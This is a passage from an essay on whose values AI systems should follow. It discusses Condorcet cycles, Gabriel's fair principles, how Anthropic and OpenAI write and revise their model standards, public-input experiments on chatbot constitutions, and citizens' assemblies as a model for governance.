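Sometimes there is no majority preference to follow. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that majorities can contradict one another. Suppose a town considers three rules for unavoidable crashes: save the greater number, save whoever is obeying the traffic laws, or brake in lane without choosing anyone. Its residents fall into three equal groups.

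| Group | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Greater number | Law-abiding | Brake in lane |
| B | Law-abiding | Brake in lane | Greater number |
| C | Brake in lane | Greater number | Law-abiding |

Two-thirds of the town (groups A and C) prefer saving the greater number to saving the law-abiding. Two-thirds (A and B) prefer saving the law-abiding to braking in lane, and two-thirds (B and C) prefer braking in lane to saving the greater number. Whichever rule the town adopts, two-thirds of its residents would rather have a different one. If the council votes between two rules and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the result.

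Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, starts from disagreement of this kind. He argues that theorists should look for fair principles for AI, which people with widely different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than try to identify the true moral principles. He considers three ways to find fair principles. People might already agree on some for different reasons, as many do on human rights. They might ask what rules they would choose if they did not know their own position in society, a condition the philosopher John Rawls called the "veil of ignorance". Or they might combine their actual views by voting or a similar procedure.

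These methods can give different answers about crashes. Human rights support the German ban, since they belong equally to people of every age. Someone behind the veil of ignorance might reject it. If a crash would kill either five pedestrians or one passenger, and she could be any of the six, she would have a five-in-six chance of being a pedestrian, so she would want the car to save the five. She might also want it to save the young, who have more years to lose. Voting could uphold or reject the ban, or produce the circle in the table. Gabriel's approach excludes principles that only one side could accept, but people who apply it still need a fair way to choose between the methods.

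### The standards that language-model developers publish

Carmakers work under traffic laws, but the general standards of language models, such as when to refuse a request or how to discuss an election, come mostly from the companies that train them. Anthropic publishes a document it calls a constitution, which it uses to train its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes the behaviour it intends for its GPT models.

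In both cases the company decides what the document contains. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) call *Claude's Constitution* the "final authority on our vision for Claude" and write that Anthropic intends to revise it as the company's understanding improves. Several Claude models are listed as authors, so the systems the standard governs had some part in writing it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a more definite procedure. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. Outsiders can send comments, and OpenAI says it has made many changes in response to public feedback.

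Both documents also specify whose instructions a model should follow. Askell and colleagues use "principals" for those whose instructions should carry weight, such as the businesses that build products on Claude and the people who use them. Claude should consider the interests of anyone else in a conversation but need not act on their behalf. If a landlord asks Claude to draft a letter to a tenant, for example, the landlord is a principal and the tenant is not, so Claude should consider the tenant's interests, but the tenant has no say in what Claude writes.

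OpenAI ranks instructions in a "chain of command". It sets limits that nobody else can override, businesses can direct their own products within those limits, and users have whatever freedom remains. OpenAI argues that training models to obey only the instructions it considers good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That is a good reason to leave most choices to users, but OpenAI still makes moral judgments when it sets the limits.

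OpenAI can also change the standards in its Model Spec. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a revision on 18 August 2026. On 29 October the company reorganised the Spec around five values, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the October text with the previous one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He found the chain of command essentially the same, but OpenAI had moved its principle on controlling side effects from the highest level to one that users can override. The change may make little practical difference, but OpenAI decided how much control users would have over the standard and could reverse that decision just as easily.

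Standards that are easy to revise have advantages. In an earlier post, *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic should not make its constitution difficult to amend yet. He thinks it is far too soon, because circumstances will change and public debate has hardly begun. Van de Poel would presumably agree, since he wants people to be able to correct a system when it surprises them. But the standards that protect users are just as easy to revise. OpenAI, for example, can drop its commitment not to optimise responses for revenue whenever it wants.

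When a company publishes its standards, outsiders can scrutinise them in ways that Amazon's job applicants could not. A reader who finds that a model avoids a topic can check whether the company intended this, and can criticise the rule. This is easier with the Model Spec, which OpenAI wrote mainly for human readers and filled with explicit rules and examples. Askell and colleagues wrote their document mainly for Claude, and generally prefer good judgement to rules. They accept some loss of predictability and transparency as a result. Readers also can't find all of Claude's standard in the text, because part of it lies in Claude's trained judgement.

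Anthropic has given up its copyright in the constitution, so anyone may rewrite it, but a rewritten version would not change Claude. A Lawfare commentator wrote that it was not yet clear whether outside examiners would have "meaningful authority" to amend the original.

### Experiments in public input

Both companies have asked members of the public what their models should do. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group, ran in 2023. About 1,000 American adults, selected to resemble the population in age, sex, income and region, proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on the proposals. The researchers rewrote the proposals with broad support as principles. They then trained one model on these principles and another on the constitution that Anthropic's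 staff had written.

About half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's. The public version emphasized objectivity and accessibility more, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. The two models scored about equally on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the public's model showed less social bias. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) finds this promising for democratic alignment but points out that the process involves a kind of majority rule.

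The researchers partly guarded against that. Their software sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, and a statement needed support in both. A small minority within either group could still be outvoted. Requiring agreement also removes the statements that divide people, so a constitution made this way gives the least guidance on the questions where people most need a fair decision. When users raise those questions, the model will still respond in some way, and its developers will have settled how, perhaps without noticing.

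Models also may not follow the principles their developers adopt. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had investigated how closely models trained in this way follow each principle in their constitutions. In its tests, models followed prohibitions fairly well but had trouble with principles that describe good behaviour, which is how the American public tended to phrase its wishes. Anthropic did not adopt the public constitution for its products, but in 2024 it announced that it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

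OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people who could read English, living in 19 countries, with a third in the United States. Without reading the Model Spec, each participant ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and explained their choices. OpenAI had its own model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

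The 80 per cent figure is less reassuring than it sounds. Two random rankings agree on half of all pairs of responses on average, so if OpenAI counted pairs, chance alone would produce 50 per cent agreement. OpenAI also acknowledges that its model had learned from human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the document.

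Staff and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI updated its guidance on political content. OpenAI said that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the chain of command, so the public had least influence over the rules that users can't override. The company had some reason for this, because participants judged responses one prompt at a time and could not see risks such as large-scale political manipulation. But it never showed participants the final proposals, so it can't be sure that it understood what they wanted.

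### More than consultation

In both projects the company chose the participants, designed the exercise and decided what to do with the answers. In 2004 the government of British Columbia gave ordinary people considerably more power. It asked 160 citizens, chosen mostly by lot, to spend much of the year studying electoral systems, and promised beforehand to put whatever they recommended to a referendum, so officials could not quietly drop the recommendation. Nearly 58 per cent of voters supported the citizens' proposal in 2005, but it failed because the government had set a threshold of 60 per cent.

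Someone other than the company would have to organise a similar panel on language models, and the panel would need enough time to hear from experts and from people the models had harmed. It would also need the power to raise its own questions. OpenAI's participants could object to a response about politics, but could not ask whether a chatbot should discuss politics with voters. The company would have to adopt the panel's decisions unless an independent body accepted its reasons for refusing. Outsiders would then have to test whether the model had changed. The power to challenge single outputs, which contestable systems provide, would help the panel find out what was going wrong, but the panel would also need the power to reopen its own earlier decisions.

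Such a panel should not be able to decide everything. A rule like Germany's, which no majority of participants could set aside, would protect those whom the others valued less. Courts usually enforce such limits, which is one reason the public can't simply replace the state. Another is that a company can withdraw its promise to obey a panel unless a law or an enforceable contract binds the company to it.

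No legislature represents all the people who use a language model, let alone those its outputs affect. OpenAI suggests it might one day offer several sets of defaults, reflecting different value systems. This could work for questions like how frank a model's answers should be when an adult asks about sex. It would not help a woman whose neighbour writes lies about her using a model with more permissive defaults. For cases like hers, people with different values need a common rule, and some of them will dislike it.

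OpenAI or Anthropic might also dislike giving a panel real authority, because they would sometimes have to release a model that followed a rule their own staff considered mistaken. Neither experiment required them to do that.
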